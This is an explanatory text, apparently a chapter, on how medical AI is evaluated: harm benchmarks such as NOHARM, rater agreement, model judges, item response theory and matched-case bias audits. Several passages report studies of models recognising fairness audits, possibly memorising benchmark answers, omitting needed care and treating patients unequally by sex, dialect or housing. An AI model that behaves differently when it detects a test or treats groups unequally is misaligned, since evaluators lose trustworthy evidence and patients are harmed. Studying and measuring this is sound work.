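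The evaluator then fixes the model version, the prompt and the settings, and starts each case in a fresh session so earlier cases can't influence later ones. Fixing the version is harder with a commercial product. According to ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, companies that want a NOHARM score submit the address of a server, which must stay available for at least 72 hours. The score applies to whatever the company is running there at the time. In July 2026 the assistant sold by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, came first. Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, reports that the head of Doximity's rival OpenEvidence objected to companies being allowed a second test. NOHARM's researchers record one repeat, for a system whose operator said it was being updated during the first test, and they published both results.

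Because model outputs are partly random, one run per case is rarely enough. *IatroBench* averages omission scores over five responses for 18 of its 60 scenarios but uses a single response for the other 42. GPT-5.2 gave no response in seven scenarios, which appear as dashes in the table of scores. Evaluators should decide in advance whether to treat a missing answer as a technical fault or a failure to help, since the choice can change a model's average.

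The last step is to report uncertainty, often with a *bootstrap*. A computer draws a new set of cases at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the scores give an approximate confidence interval.

Whether a benchmark can distinguish two models depends on what the analysis resamples. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, a test of medical triage, compares 190 pairs of models. It can distinguish the models in 140 pairs when it resamples patients within each medical condition, but in only 86 when it also resamples the conditions. The figure of 140 is right for claims about other patients with the same conditions, and 86 for claims about medicine more widely. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, but the test cannot distinguish it from four other models.

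### From exam questions to harm

Early medical benchmarks consisted of exam questions, such as those in MedQA. In September 2026 a model from OpenEvidence became the first to answer every MedQA question correctly, as Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. MedQA therefore can't show whether a newer model is better than that one. MedQA was a poor guide to practice even before then, as Alaa and colleagues found when they matched exam questions to hospital records. An earlier version of *First, do NOHARM*, which covered 31 models, found no significant correlation between MedQA scores and its measure of safety.

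Real questions need written answers, which are harder to mark. Older software counted the word sequences that an answer shared with a reference text. This method penalises a correct answer that uses different words and may give "do not take aspirin" nearly the same mark as "take aspirin".

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics instead. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians helped write the criteria for judging the model's final reply. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and another model decides which ones the reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum available. For example, a rubric for chest pain might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began and −8 for suggesting an antacid first. A reply that does only the first and last would earn 2 of 15 points, or 13%.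 One weakness of adding up points is that enough points for minor merits can outweigh the penalty for a dangerous sentence.

MedHELM covers more kinds of work. McKinney and colleagues describe it as a set of 121 clinical tasks, including decision support, note writing, patient messaging, research and administration. A hospital that wants help with notes can look at the note-writing scores alone. These are more useful to it than the overall average because a model can write good notes and still give poor advice on treatment.

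Harm-based benchmarks penalize some mistakes more than others. In Cortico's test, the penalty is 7 points for missing a serious case and 1 point for escalating a harmless one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, while a system that always named the right danger but escalated every patient would score 42.7.

### NOHARM

NOHARM scores whole treatment plans. *First, do NOHARM* drew its cases from 4,356 electronic requests from primary care doctors to specialists at Stanford Health Care. Three physicians selected 149 candidates and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. A case entered the benchmark only if all the specialists who reviewed it approved both the case and the recommended care. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Requiring unanimous approval makes the reference answers more reliable, but it probably also removed some cases on which good specialists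 disagree.

To list what a model might recommend, the researchers had eight LLMs propose good and bad actions for each case, then merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions. Three physicians from a panel of 29 independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means carrying it out could cause such harm. Scores of 4 to 6 mark actions of uncertain value. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it drops to moderate.

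In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab but wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the scoring program found no errors in this answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving her preventive medication and then infusing the drug more slowly.

The main score combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of the model's recommendations that the physicians considered appropriate, and *recall* is the share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended. Both weight mild, moderate and severe harms as 1, 8 and 24. The final score is their harmonic mean:

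F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a case has four appropriate actions, weighted 24, 8, 1 and 1, and a model recommends only the last three. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 10/34, or 29%, so its F1 is 45%. Without the weights, its recall would be 75% and its F1 would be 86%.

The researchers chose these weights because nearby values gave nearly the same ranking of models. This stability does not show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

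The latest version tested 20 general LLMs and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. In *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) report that, among widely used models, GPT-5.5 did best at 8.9% and Llama 4 Maverick did worst at 24.5%. Several clinical tools did better than the leading general models.

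More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, according to *No-Harm-Jury*. The rubric's design partly explains this. In the earlier version, omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors, but they would have made up 63.9% even for a system that picked actions at random. *First, do NOHARM* also acknowledges that its strict scoring program often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it.

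Llama 4 Maverick's rate of severe errors rose from around 9% of cases in the earlier version to 24.5%. At the time, it was statistically tied with four other systems for the lowest rate. The model's weights are public, and the number of cases and physician ratings stayed the same, but the researchers revised the prompts and the scoring. Most of the rise therefore probably comes from changes in the test.

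The number of cases also needs care. The full benchmark has 1,100 items, which Lazarus describes as 1,100 real clinical cases. They are in fact the 100 cases, each in its original form and in ten variations that should not affect the right advice. Scores on versions of the same case are similar, with a correlation between 0.5 and 0.85. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent cases:

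effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here n is 1,100, m is 11, the number of versions of each case, and r is the correlation. The result is between 116 and 183. NOHARM accounts for this correlation in its confidence intervals by resampling whole cases, with all their versions.

### Potential and actual harm

In NOHARM, "potential for severe harm" means that physicians expect a patient could suffer severe harm if someone followed the answer exactly and did nothing else. No patient in the benchmark received the advice. A rough way to connect the two is

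P(injury) = P(harmful answer) × P(someone follows it) × P(injury if followed)

The second and third terms are each conditional on the one before. If 8.9% of answers were potentially harmful, doctors followed 30% of those without correction, and 10% of the patients affected were injured, about 0.27% of answers would lead to an injury. Only the 8.9% comes from a benchmark. The other two figures are invented, and measuring the real rates would require a study of people using the system.

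Klaus and MacCarthy's claim that GPT-5.5's health answers could cause severe harm almost one time in ten is too broad, because it rests on doctor-written questions that puzzled a primary care doctor enough to consult a specialist. A patient asking about a cold poses an easier question. But patients may leave out facts that a doctor would include, and people working with a chatbot can do worse than the chatbot alone. The rate for the public could therefore be higher or lower than the benchmark rate.

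Doing nothing produced more potential harm than any of the models did. In the earlier version, ten internists answered 30 of the cases without AI, and the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than they did on safety. NOHARM gives good evidence that current models leave out important actions on difficult consultations, but it can't show whether patients would be better off without the models.

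Even the ranking may not carry over to another test. Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared three general models with two clinical tools on 100 questions from physicians. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that the general models did better, the reverse of NOHARM's result. The tests used different questions and rubrics and partly different products, so both results may be correct. Prompts also affect results. In NOHARM, the general models did best when told to be thorough, while many of the clinical tools did better without that instruction. The test whose questions and prompts more closely resemble the planned use is more useful to a buyer.

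### Agreement between human raters

All these scores depend on human judgment, so evaluators check whether different people reach the same verdict. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which two raters agree, but it can be misleadingly high when one verdict is much more common. If 95% of answers are safe, two raters who call everything safe without reading will agree every time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

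κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater had given the same number of each verdict but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two physicians rate 100 chatbot answers:

| | Second rater: unsafe | Second rater: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: unsafe | 4 | 3 | 7 |
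| First rater: safe | 3 | 90 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The two physicians agree on 94 answers, so pₒ = 0.94. By chance, both would say "unsafe" with probability 0.07 × 0.07 and "safe" with probability 0.93 × 0.93. These sum to a pₑ of about 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or about 0.54, which a common convention calls moderate agreement. The table shows the problem more directly, because both physicians called only four answers unsafe out of the ten that at least one of them called unsafe.

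Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the same raters had agreed on 47 unsafe and 47 safe answers and again disagreed on six, raw agreement would still be 94%, but kappa would be 0.88. Evaluators should therefore publish the full table of verdicts. For graded scales, they can use *weighted kappa*, which counts a disagreement between "mild" and "severe" more heavily than one between "mild" and "moderate".

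Medical studies of LLMs often have too few raters to learn much from such checks. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025, 22 of which had only one or two raters. Most panels consisted of clinicians from a single specialty. Only 12 studies rated whether an answer could cause harm, and eight checked whether repeated answers to the same question were consistent.

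The studies also used the same words differently. Yang and colleagues had to classify "usefulness" as relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the study, and five studies gave no definitions for their ratings. In some studies, clinicians judged whether patients would understand an answer, although patients could have judged that themselves. Yang and colleagues recommend specific descriptions of each score, example answers and a practice round before rating begins.

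### Scoring by another model

A physician who spent five minutes on each of NOHARM's 1,100 items would need about 92 hours to score one system. Evaluators therefore often have an LLM apply the rubric, a method known as *LLM-as-a-judge*. This makes it practical to repeat runs and to score a new model soon after its release.

NOHARM's judge uses one model to identify the actions in an answer and match them to the physicians' list, then a second to correct mistakes. The researchers checked the judge against 1,410 labels from three physicians. On this narrow task, it agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (average weighted kappas of 0.80 and 0.78, respectively).

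McKinney and colleagues warn that a judge can strongly prefer answers from its own model family. They recommend choosing a judge from a different family than the models being tested and using the same judge throughout a study. NOHARM's judge consisted of Google models, and Google systems were among those tested. Its researchers repeated the review stage with a Claude model, which agreed with the physicians equally well, and OpenAI's models performed best under both judges. This suggests that the judge's preference didn't determine first place, though a small preference could still affect the lower rankings.

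To check a judge model, an evaluator can have at least two people rate a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or the names of the models that wrote them. The sample should include extra answers that the judge called unsafe or borderline, because a random sample may contain hardly any. It should also include answers that the judge passed, since only these can reveal dangers it missed. The evaluator then compares how closely the judge agrees with people to how closely people agree with each other. The average difference between human and judge scores for each model family can show whether the judge favours some families.

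In *Performance of Large Language Models in Oral Health Consultations*, Shen, Zhang and Liu (2026) found that LLM judges agreed poorly with dentists. They asked six models nine dental questions in Chinese, twice, and had two dentists and three LLM judges rate the 108 answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and practicality. They measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the raters. It was 0.86 for the dentists' average score, 0.54 for the judges' average, and only 0.22 between the dentists and the judges. The judges scored answers 0.39 points lower on average, but the gap varied so much that adjusting their scores by a constant would not fix it.

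Adding judges would improve their agreement without necessarily making them right. If single raters have a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

A single judge in this study had a reliability of 0.28, which implies 0.54 for the average of three judges. Averaging sixteen would match the dentists' 0.86. But if all sixteen overlooked the same missing warning, averaging their scores would not correct the error. The same limit applies to the panel of models that *No-Harm-Jury* proposes for rating medical harm.

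The dental study is small, and its two dentists were also two of the researchers. Most answers received high marks, which lowers an intraclass correlation much as rare verdicts lower kappa. Still, the contrast with NOHARM suggests that model judges are more dependable at checking for specific content than at rating quality. NOHARM's judge mostly had to decide whether an answer contained a particular action from a list that physicians had already rated, while the dental judges had to form their own view of how accurate or practical an answer was. Shen and colleagues found that the largest disagreements concerned preventive care and precautions for special groups of patients.

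### Item response theory

A percentage score mixes the model's ability with the difficulty of the questions. Educational testers faced the same problem with students who sat different versions of an exam, and developed *item response theory* to separate the two. A common form gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The *discrimination*, a, describes how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones.

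Suppose model A has an ability of 1.5, model B has an ability of 0.5, and a is 1 for every question. On easy questions with b = −1, A gets 92% right and B gets 82%. On hard questions with b = 1.5, A gets 50% and B gets 27%. If one laboratory tested A on the hard set and another tested B on the easy set, the raw scores would rank B (82%) above A (50%), even though A has the higher ability.

A statistical program estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together by finding the values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. A question that even strong models miss receives a high difficulty, and a model that answers such questions correctly receives a high ability. To compare results from two sets of questions, the sets need some questions or some models in common. Otherwise, the program can't distinguish a harder set from a weaker group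 of models. A perfect score doesn't show how high a model's ability is, because any ability above a certain level could produce it.

The standard form makes three strong assumptions. The first is that ability is a single quantity, but medical knowledge and willingness to help may vary separately. The second is that, for a model of given ability, success on one question does not affect the chance of success on another. Treating NOHARM's eleven versions of each case as separate questions would violate this. The third is that a question is equally difficult for every model, which is false if one of them saw the answer in training. If a weak model gets unexpectedly many hard questions right, evaluators can take this as a warning that it may have memorised the answers.

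People who evaluate LLMs also have less data than exam boards. An exam may have thousands of candidates, while a benchmark may have only twenty or thirty models, many of them closely related. Estimates of each question's difficulty are therefore less certain than they would be with the same number of answers from unrelated models.

Evaluators often use item response theory to shorten a test by keeping the questions that best separate the models. In a safety test, this procedure would tend to remove a question about a fatal drug interaction that almost every model answers correctly, because the question separates them poorly. Neither a question's difficulty nor how well it separates the models measures how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone, so evaluators have to consider that harm separately when deciding which questions to keep.

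## Auditing for unequal treatment with matched cases

A model can score well on a benchmark and still give worse answers about some groups of people than about others. To check for this, evaluators have adapted correspondence audits, field experiments in which social scientists send employers matched job applications. The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), for which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly assigned each résumé a white-sounding or a Black-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Some of the gap may reflect what the names suggested besides race, such as social class.

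### From employers to language models

Evaluators now test LLMs with matched cases in the same way. In medicine, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) traces the method to Q-Pain, a 2021 set of pain cases on which GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender. Another early test, *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, added "White" or "Black" to 45 written cases and scored the model's diagnoses and triage advice again.

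These tests involve no employer, and in practice a nurse or recruiter might overrule the model. An audit result, like a benchmark score, is therefore only indirect evidence about what happens to people.

Audits of LLMs can be more exact than audits of employers. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer different résumés and compare averages. A model in a fresh session has no memory of earlier sessions, so an evaluator can submit the same case under every name and compare the answers pair by pair. Repeating cases is also cheap, and Young and Matthews paid about $15 for all the commercial responses in their pain study. But repeating a case does not add a new one, as the two emergency scenarios in the ChatGPT Health test showed.

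A model may also recognise the test, because its training text may well include descriptions of earlier audits and even the names they used. The employers in Boston and Chicago, by contrast, didn't know that anyone was studying them.

### Choosing cases and cues

An evaluator starts with cases in which the right answer is the same for both groups, since otherwise a difference in the answers may be medically justified. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of emergency triage, therefore excluded pregnancy, ovarian and prostate complaints from its gender comparison.

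The cases also need to leave room for judgment. In a pilot for the pain study, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. A copied number can't reveal bias, so Young and Matthews replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour, such as pacing and grimacing.

The next choice is the cue, the detail that signals group membership. Names are popular, but they also suggest age, class and region, and no name reliably signals that someone is poor. For *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) looked for other indirect cues, such as praying five times a day, and asked people which group each one brought to mind. Only 60 of the 140 candidate cues drew enough agreement to be used. None of the cues for race did, so the benchmark doesn't cover race.

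Using several cues for each group, such as different names, helps auditors avoid mistaking the effect of one cue for a bias involving the whole group. In the pain study, Google's gemma3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men. The study used two names for white men, and nearly all of the gap came from one of them, Greg Baker. The model rated other patients' pain 0.133 points higher than his on a ten-point scale, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only white man, the result would have looked like a bias affecting seven groups. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, so it may be due to chance.

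The evaluator then runs each case under every cue, if possible with the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Sharing a seed can remove some of the random differences between the answers. However, some services ignore the seed, and in the pain study it made no difference for half of the 22 configurations that accepted one.

Each group must also get the same cases. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) first found that rewording a hiring prompt lowered the ratings of applicants with Black names by 0.32 points. They then discovered that in this part of their study they had given those names to weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

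### The noise floor

Models can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 clinical cases ten times each through an LLM agent and compared its decisions between runs. The decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. This rate, the noise floor, ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, which the agent had no criteria for judging.

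The floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next word, removed the variation in three of four models the researchers ran on their own computer. A model hosted by a commercial service still gave contradictory answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Evaluators therefore have to measure the floor on the system they are auditing, with the settings they will use.

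Bellibatlu and colleagues also worked out how the floor relates to the flip rate, the share of decisions that change when the evaluator changes the cue. Suppose the model says "yes" with probability p₀ for one version of a case and p₁ for the other. Two runs of the same version disagree with probability f = 2p(1 − p). One run of each version disagrees with probability

d = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = (f₀ + f₁)/2 + (p₁ − p₀)²

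The flip rate is therefore the average floor of the two versions plus the square of the real effect. If a name lowers a patient's chance of a "yes" by 10 percentage points, the flip rate is only one percentage point above that average. Such a small difference is easy to miss, so a flip rate no higher than the floor is weak evidence of fairness.

The floor also has to be measured on both versions of the case. Suppose the model says "yes" to a white patient half the time and to a Black patient every time. Two runs of the white patient's case disagree 50% of the time, and so do one run of the white patient's case and one of the Black patient's. An evaluator who measured the floor only on the white patient's case would find no excess disagreement between the versions. The Black patient's answers never vary, so the average floor is 25%, and the 50% disagreement between versions is clearly above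 it.

Flip rates also don't show which group the changed answers favour. McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose answers differ and counts how many favour each group. If the cue has no effect, each of these pairs is equally likely to favour either group.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator submits 1,000 emergency cases to a model, each once under a white-sounding name and once under a Black-sounding name. Swapping the name changes the decision about whether to send the patient to hospital in 120 cases. When the evaluator reruns both versions with identical prompts, an average of 90 decisions per 1,000 change.

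We would expect about 90 of the 120 flips from noise alone, so they do not mean that the model treated 120 people unfairly. The excess is 30, or 3 percentage points. Treating the two counts as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 5.7 points for this excess, so the names probably do affect some answers. By the formula above, a 17-point shift in every case would produce an excess of 3 points, because 0.17² is about 0.03.

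Of the 120 flips, 65 go against the Black patient and 55 go in the patient's favour. McNemar's test gives

χ² = (65 − 55)²/(65 + 55) = 0.83

and a p-value of about 0.36. A split at least this uneven would be common if the names had no effect. The net disadvantage is 10 decisions in 1,000, or 1 point. The model may be reacting to particular names, or treating Black patients worse in some kinds of case and better in others, so that the effects cancel.

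The evaluator can report that the test *detected no difference* in the overall rate, but needs an equivalence test to say that a difference was *excluded*. Before the audit, the evaluator sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference that everyone involved agrees to treat as negligible. The usual test then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. (It is 90% and not 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.) Here the interval runs from 0.8 points in favour of Black patients to 2.8 points against them. The audit therefore excludes a difference that matters if the margin is 3 points, but can't settle whether there is one if the margin is 2 points.

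The margin is a value judgment. A 3-point gap sounds small, but among a million patients it would come to 30,000 decisions.

### Many comparisons and planted disparities

An audit of four groups, three tasks and three answer formats involves 36 comparisons. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. Evaluators correct for this in two common ways.

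The *Holm* procedure limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and accepts the ones before it as findings. The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure is more lenient, and aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings to 5%. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, then accepts the k smallest. If seven comparisons give p-values of 0.005, 0.012 and five values above 0.05, Holm accepts only the first, while Benjamini-Hochberg accepts the first two.

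Both corrections make real differences easier to miss, so an audit that finds nothing after correction needs evidence that it could have detected a difference. One way to get this evidence is to plant a disparity of known size and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this in their triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but for disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 the intervals included zero. The published ranking effect they wanted to check was 0.067, so these tests do not show that the audit would have detected it.

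Planting a disparity in the rankings also tests only the analysis of those rankings, not whether the prompts would expose bias in a model. An evaluator could check the prompts by instructing a model to favour one group and then auditing it in the usual way.

Another control checks whether a model ignores all added information. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added clinical facts that should change the answer. When they wrote that a child was having a seizure on arrival, the most stable model in their audit raised the urgency in every case.

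### When the cue matters more than the group

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether an evaluation's results depend on the cue used to signal a user's demographic group. They used 14.8 million prompts in which users asked three models whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone had treated them illegally. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. They signalled race with a name, an explicit label, earlier conversations with real users, or a version of the question rewritten in African American English.

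The study measured how much each cue changed the answer to each prompt, compared with no cue, and whether different cues changed the same prompts in the same way. Different lists of Black names had nearly identical effects, with a correlation of about 0.99. The effects of names and explicit labels for Black users had a lower correlation, about 0.84, and those of dialect correlated with the other cues at only about 0.49. Overall, the form of the cue affected the answers more than the race it signalled. The correlation was 0.98 between Black and white users with the same type of cue, and 0.66 between different types of cue for the same race.

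Black and white users could get unequal advice even with a correlation of 0.98, because constant differences don't affect a correlation. A model could suggest $2,000 less to every Black user and still produce a correlation of 1. When Tonneau and colleagues compared average outcomes, they usually found little or no racial gap when names or earlier conversations signalled race, but often found one when dialect or explicit labels did. For legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users with some cues and white users with others.

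An audit with names alone would therefore have missed differences that appeared with dialect. But dialect changes the question's wording as well as the user's apparent race. A model that handles non-standard grammar badly would give some Black users worse advice even if it didn't otherwise react to race. Those users would be harmed whether the cause was grammar or race, but the remedy would differ.

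### Hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether a reversal found in a benchmark about charitable aid also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. In that benchmark, models favoured minority applicants when rating aid requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. For each of the three fields, Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 profiles, changed only the names, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four applicants. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

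None of the 36 planned comparisons survived correction, and the reversal did not appear. How much this excludes depends on the task:

| Task | Result for Black compared with white names | Was a difference of the earlier size excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating job applicants (1 to 5) | 0.047 points higher | Yes, narrowly: bound of 0.084 against a margin of 0.090 |
| Ranking job applicants | No difference detected | Yes, after more data: bound of 0.052 positions against a margin of 0.067 |
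| Ranking loan applicants and patients | No difference detected | No: the test could reliably detect only gaps of 0.132 and 0.232 positions |

A difference can be detectable and still fall inside the margin. In the rating result, the interval for the 0.047-point advantage just excluded zero before correction. For ranking job applicants, the original sample was too small, and Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 sets of four applicants after seeing the first estimate. They disclosed this, but it makes the result somewhat less secure than if they had fixed the sample in advance. They also took their margins from the earlier study's effects, which is sensible for checking that study but doesn't establish that smaller gaps are harmless.

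The order of the list affected the rankings about as much as any demographic characteristic did. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so position may not matter more. An employer can remove the advantage by shuffling the list and ranking it several times.

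The researchers also tested whether models recognise an audit. In a separate session, they showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request had been for. When the request had contained four identical applications under names of different races, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time without any hint. When the researchers disguised the comparison by varying the quality of the applications, this fell to 2%. When a multiple-choice question listed a fairness test as an option, the models picked it for 70% of the disguised requests. They also picked it for 74% of similar requests that contained no racial comparison, so listing the option had evidently prompted the answer.

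The models always gave otherwise identical applications equal ranks, whether the applicants differed in race or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The equal ranks across race may therefore not be a sign that the models recognised a test and behaved well. Equal ranks for otherwise identical applications are poor evidence for or against racial bias. To learn about bias from rankings, evaluators need to vary the applications and balance the names across them.

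### Pain ratings and opioid decisions

Doctors in the United States have long undertreated pain in Black and Hispanic patients, so Young and Matthews expected that models might do the same. They tested 17 models, some in several configurations, on six cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain. They varied each patient's race or ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic or white) and gender (man or woman), signalling them with either a label or a name. They then compared every other group with white men on the same case.

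In the larger part of the study, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole set. When Young and Matthews corrected within each configuration separately, six were significant, and all six favoured Black patients, who received slightly higher pain ratings or more offers of opioids. Changing the patient's identity altered the answer only slightly more often than asking the same question again.

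In the study, every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on the ten-point scale, which is stronger evidence of equal treatment than failing to find a difference. Young and Matthews acknowledge that this margin is generous, but 237 of 238 differences on the Q-Pain cases were also equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The models did not rate pain much lower because of a patient's race or sex in these cases.

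The opioid results are weaker. With a margin of 10 percentage points, 229 of 238 differences in offering an opioid passed the equivalence test, but only 170 passed with a margin of 5 points. In the first part of the study, which used only the six cases, the data could not rule out gaps of about 20 points. More than half of the configurations also offered an opioid in at least 95% of answers about white men, which left few decisions close enough for a patient's identity to change them.

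Differences between models were much larger. The share of answers recommending the high dose for a white man ranged from 6% to 93%. Even two copies of the same Gemma model, a compressed one on a local computer and a fuller one on a commercial service, differed by about 25 percentage points. A hospital therefore can't rely on an audit of a different copy of the model it uses.

Young and Matthews did not preregister either part of the study, and they wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first results. This matters less for the equivalence findings on pain, which hold across very different models, than it would for a single surprising gap.

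### Audits that find disparities

Other audits report large effects. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews took 9,346 cases from real emergency records, switched each patient's gender and first name, and asked five models for an urgency level from 1 to 5. Between 9.9% and 43.8% of the answers changed, well above the 5% they had allowed for chance.

The researchers measured the noise floor directly for only one model, Gemini-3-Flash, and found 0.4%. The other models can be roughly checked using another part of the study, which removed the name, age and gender from every case. This should have made the two versions of each pair the same, so any remaining flips should be mostly noise. The last column below is calculated from the published flip rates and ratios.

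| Model | Answers changed by the swap | Answers changed with identity removed | Flips against women for each flip against men | Net disadvantage for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 points |

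Nemotron has the most alarming flip rate, at 43.8%, but its answers changed even more often when gender was removed from the cases. Most of its flips are therefore probably due to instability, which is dangerous for all patients in triage. DeepSeek's flip rate also looks like noise, but its flips went against women more than twice as often as against men. Noise should split about evenly, so this is good evidence of unequal treatment, which the flip rate alone would not have shown.

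The net disadvantages are similar in size to an earlier finding that Young and Matthews describe. In an audit of more than 150,000 admissions at a hospital in Bordeaux, a model gave less urgent scores about 2.1% more often when the patient was described as a woman. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) also reports biases in emergency triage that depend on the combination of sex and race.

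Socioeconomic cues have produced bigger effects. Aljohani and colleagues took 352 children's emergency cases and added one phrase at a time about the child's race, language, insurance, housing or other circumstances. Although they prompted the models to ignore such information, Qwen2.5-7B, a widely used model, changed its answer in 15.9% of cases when the phrase described the child as white and in 19.0% when it described the child as Black. The model gave identical answers when the researchers repeated prompts unchanged, so these changes are not random variation.

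The comparison was with a case that had no added phrase, and almost any extra text might have moved some answers, so these results are not evidence of a racial gap either. A fairer test compares the phrases with each other. Shifts towards less urgent care exceeded shifts towards more urgent care by 1.7% of cases for the label "White" and 2.0% for "Non-Hispanic Black", which is almost no difference.

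By contrast, adding a phrase about stable housing led the model to rate a net 17.6% of cases as less urgent, while a phrase about homelessness or unstable housing led it to rate a net 13.1% as more urgent. The model therefore put homeless children ahead of others with the same symptoms. Some clinicians might defend this as caution, but it conflicts with the instructions and would make other children wait longer in a crowded department.

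In other audits, homeless patients are treated worse. Young and Matthews cite one in which Jarrett and colleagues compared changes in triage priority with what later happened to the patients. Jarrett's team found harmful changes when the record mentioned homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use, but not for race, language or insurance.

Indirect cues can also bring out stereotypes that explicit labels do not. Vedula and colleagues gave 11 models questions that lacked enough information to answer, such as which of two people has a good memory. Open-weight models gave stereotyped answers over six times as often when the text implied a person's group as when it named the group. Bias was strongest for caste and weakest for gender. However, these questions reveal associations, and a model that gives stereotyped answers to them may still make the same treatment decision for people from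 different groups.

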